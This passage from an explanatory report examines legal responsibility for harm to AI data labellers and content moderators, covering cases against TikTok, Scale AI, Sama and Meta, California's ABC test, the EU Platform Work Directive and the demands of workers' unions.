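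An earlier case shows that an arbitration agreement can cover claims against a company that did not sign it. Telus, a contractor, hired Ashley Velez to moderate videos for TikTok. She sued TikTok, but not Telus, over psychological harm. In *Young et al v. ByteDance Inc. et al* (2023), the US District Court for the Northern District of California sent her claim to arbitration based on her agreement with Telus.

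Judge Vince Chhabria rejected the part of TikTok's argument that an arbitrator should decide whether the dispute belonged in arbitration. According to Courthouse News, he said this would lead to absurd results, because even a stranger who assaulted Velez after work could try to use the same clause. The ruling doesn't decide the Scale case, which involves different agreements, but it shows that a company can benefit in court from a worker's contract without being a party to it.

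Scale has settled a different lawsuit, about wages. Steve McKinney, a former worker, filed it in December 2024 and claimed that Scale had wrongly treated its workers as independent contractors. According to *Scale AI Pays $12.5 Million*, a post by King & Siegel, a law firm that represents employees, McKinney also alleged that Scale's software took periodic screenshots of workers' computers, and that the company cut their pay when tasks ran over its time estimates and moved them to lower-paid projects without notice.

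Scale denied liability but agreed to pay $12.5 million to settle wage claims, and a San Francisco court gave the settlement preliminary approval. It covers people who worked for Scale, its subsidiary Smart Ecosystem or the staffing firm HireArt while living in California between 10 December 2020 and 28 February 2026. Workers who lived elsewhere, such as labellers in Nairobi or prompt writers in Texas, get nothing from it. Because the settlement is over wages, it does not establish that the material harmed anyone.

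Gazetteer SF reported that the US Department of Labor dropped an investigation of Scale in May 2025. On the same day, a former worker in New York sued Scale and HireArt, alleging wage theft.

### Sama and Meta in the Kenyan courts

The Kenyan cases concern people who moderated Facebook posts for Sama, so they can't settle what OpenAI owed the people who labelled text for ChatGPT. They are still relevant because in both arrangements a large American company supplied the material and Sama hired people in Nairobi to look at it.

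Daniel Motaung, a South African moderator, sued Sama and Meta in May 2022, alleging human trafficking, irregular pay, inadequate mental health support and union busting. A month later, the companies' lawyers asked for a gag order, arguing that his comments to the press could prejudice the case. Nothias, a scholar at New York University, describes the case in an overview based on a talk he gave in March 2026.

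In March 2023, 183 other moderators sued over their dismissal. Meta had decided to close the moderation hub that Sama ran, and the workers say Meta told its new contractor, Majorel, not to hire them. Meta's lawyers argued that a Kenyan court had no power over a company based elsewhere, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. The lawyers also said that Meta did not employ the moderators.

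The judges have mostly disagreed so far. One held, before any trial, that Meta was the moderators' "true employer", partly because they worked in Facebook's own software. In June 2023, the employment court also ordered Meta to provide "medical, psychiatric, and psychological care", which put the duty of care on the company that supplied the material instead of leaving it with the contractor. But the order was temporary, and in December the court refused the workers' request to hold Meta in contempt.

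Mediation also failed. The parties had 21 days to settle, and the workers' lawyer, Mercy Mutemi, accused the companies of stalling. In September 2024, Kenya's Court of Appeal allowed both cases to proceed. Capital News reported in February 2026 that the employment court had postponed a further ruling in the two cases, delaying the trial again. By then, almost four years had passed since Motaung filed his claim. People with PTSD can't wait that long for treatment, which is a good reason to include care in the original contract.

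Sama stopped moderating content for Meta but continued to label AI data for it, according to WHIO, an American broadcaster. Meta ended that work too in April 2026, soon after some workers told journalists they were seeing intimate footage from Meta's smart glasses. Meta said Sama did not meet its standards. Capital FM's *Sama to lay off 1,108 Nairobi staff after Meta contract exit* (2026) reports that Sama tried to keep the contract before issuing redundancy notices.

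Sama promised the 1,108 workers counselling and full medical benefits. Kenyan law also entitles them to notice and at least 15 days' pay for each completed year of service, according to WeeTracker's *How Losing One Client Suddenly Collapsed 1000+ Jobs In Kenya’s AI Hub* (2026). That minimum comes to 45 days' pay for someone with three years' service and nothing for someone with ten months' service.

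On 9 November, Perrigo (2026) reported in *Former Meta and OpenAI Contractor Sama Liquidates, Citing Lawsuits* that Sama was winding down and selling its assets. He had seen a letter from the company to its creditors. Sama blamed the lawsuits against it, which must have been expensive to defend for years. They were probably not the only cause, because the company had lost its biggest client seven months earlier.

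Sama's closure is a better argument for making developers share the liability than for the objection a developer could raise, that legal claims destroy jobs. Former workers who win damages from Sama may find little left to collect, and a closed company can't provide therapy. If the courts ultimately rule that Meta was not responsible, the moderators may have nobody else to turn to.

### Who is legally responsible?

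Responsibility depends partly on who controls the work, and each party controls a different part of it:

| Party | What it usually controls | Where the cost of illness can fall |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | The material, the rules for judging it and the price | On the developer, if a court treats it as the employer or finds it negligent |
| Contractor or platform | Hiring, pay, tasks and access to care | On the contractor, if the worker is its employee or it was negligent |
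| Worker | Which tasks to accept, within limits | On the worker, if nobody else is liable |

California mainly uses the "ABC test" to decide whether a worker is an employee. The law presumes that a worker is an employee unless the company proves that the worker is free from its control, does work outside its usual business, and runs an independent business of the same kind. King & Siegel argue that Scale would have struggled to prove the first two, since it monitored workers closely and its whole business is data. Employees have a right to the minimum wage, overtime, breaks and repayment of expenses.

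None of this gives workers a specific right to avoid traumatic material. They have to rely on general duties, such as the duty of care in negligence law, or on their contracts. A negligence claim doesn't always require an employment relationship, so it may be the best way to sue a developer that hired workers through an intermediary.

The EU has gone further on platform work. Its Platform Work Directive, which member states had to write into national law by 2 December 2026, presumes that a platform employs people whose work it directs and controls. It also requires platforms to assess the risks that automated management poses to their employees, including risks to mental health. The directive applies only to work done in the EU, so it does not cover a European company's labellers in Kenya.

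Even without a court ruling or a new law, developers could use their contracts to set workers' hours, their right to switch tasks and the length of their aftercare, and then check that contractors comply. They could also set aside money for treatment in case a contractor closes.

### What workers ask for

In May 2023, more than 150 people who had worked on content for Meta, ByteDance and OpenAI formed Africa's first union of content moderators, with support from the Communication Workers Union of Kenya. A central demand in Motaung's case is that moderators in Kenya get mental health support similar to what Facebook offers in other countries.

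Such support has a precedent. In 2020, Facebook agreed to pay $52 million to moderators in the United States and to give them access to weekly coaching with mental health professionals. It also agreed to mute videos by default and show them in black and white. If these protections are reasonable for moderators in the United States, it is hard to see why moderators in Nairobi should go without them.

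In the United States, AWU-CWA and TechEquity want companies to let data workers organise and bargain without fear of breaking non-disclosure agreements. Companies have legitimate reasons to keep users' private messages and the details of their safeguards secret, but a worker should be able to tell a doctor, a union or a regulator what kind of material caused their distress. An agreement that prevents this also makes it harder for new recruits to learn what the job involves.

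The two groups also want companies to treat data workers as skilled people whose judgment can improve the product. Health insurance would be a practical start, since only 23% of the workers the groups surveyed had it through their employer. Epstein Becker & Green, a law firm that represents employers, recommends many of the same protections, but not collective bargaining, which would let workers enforce those protections without suing.
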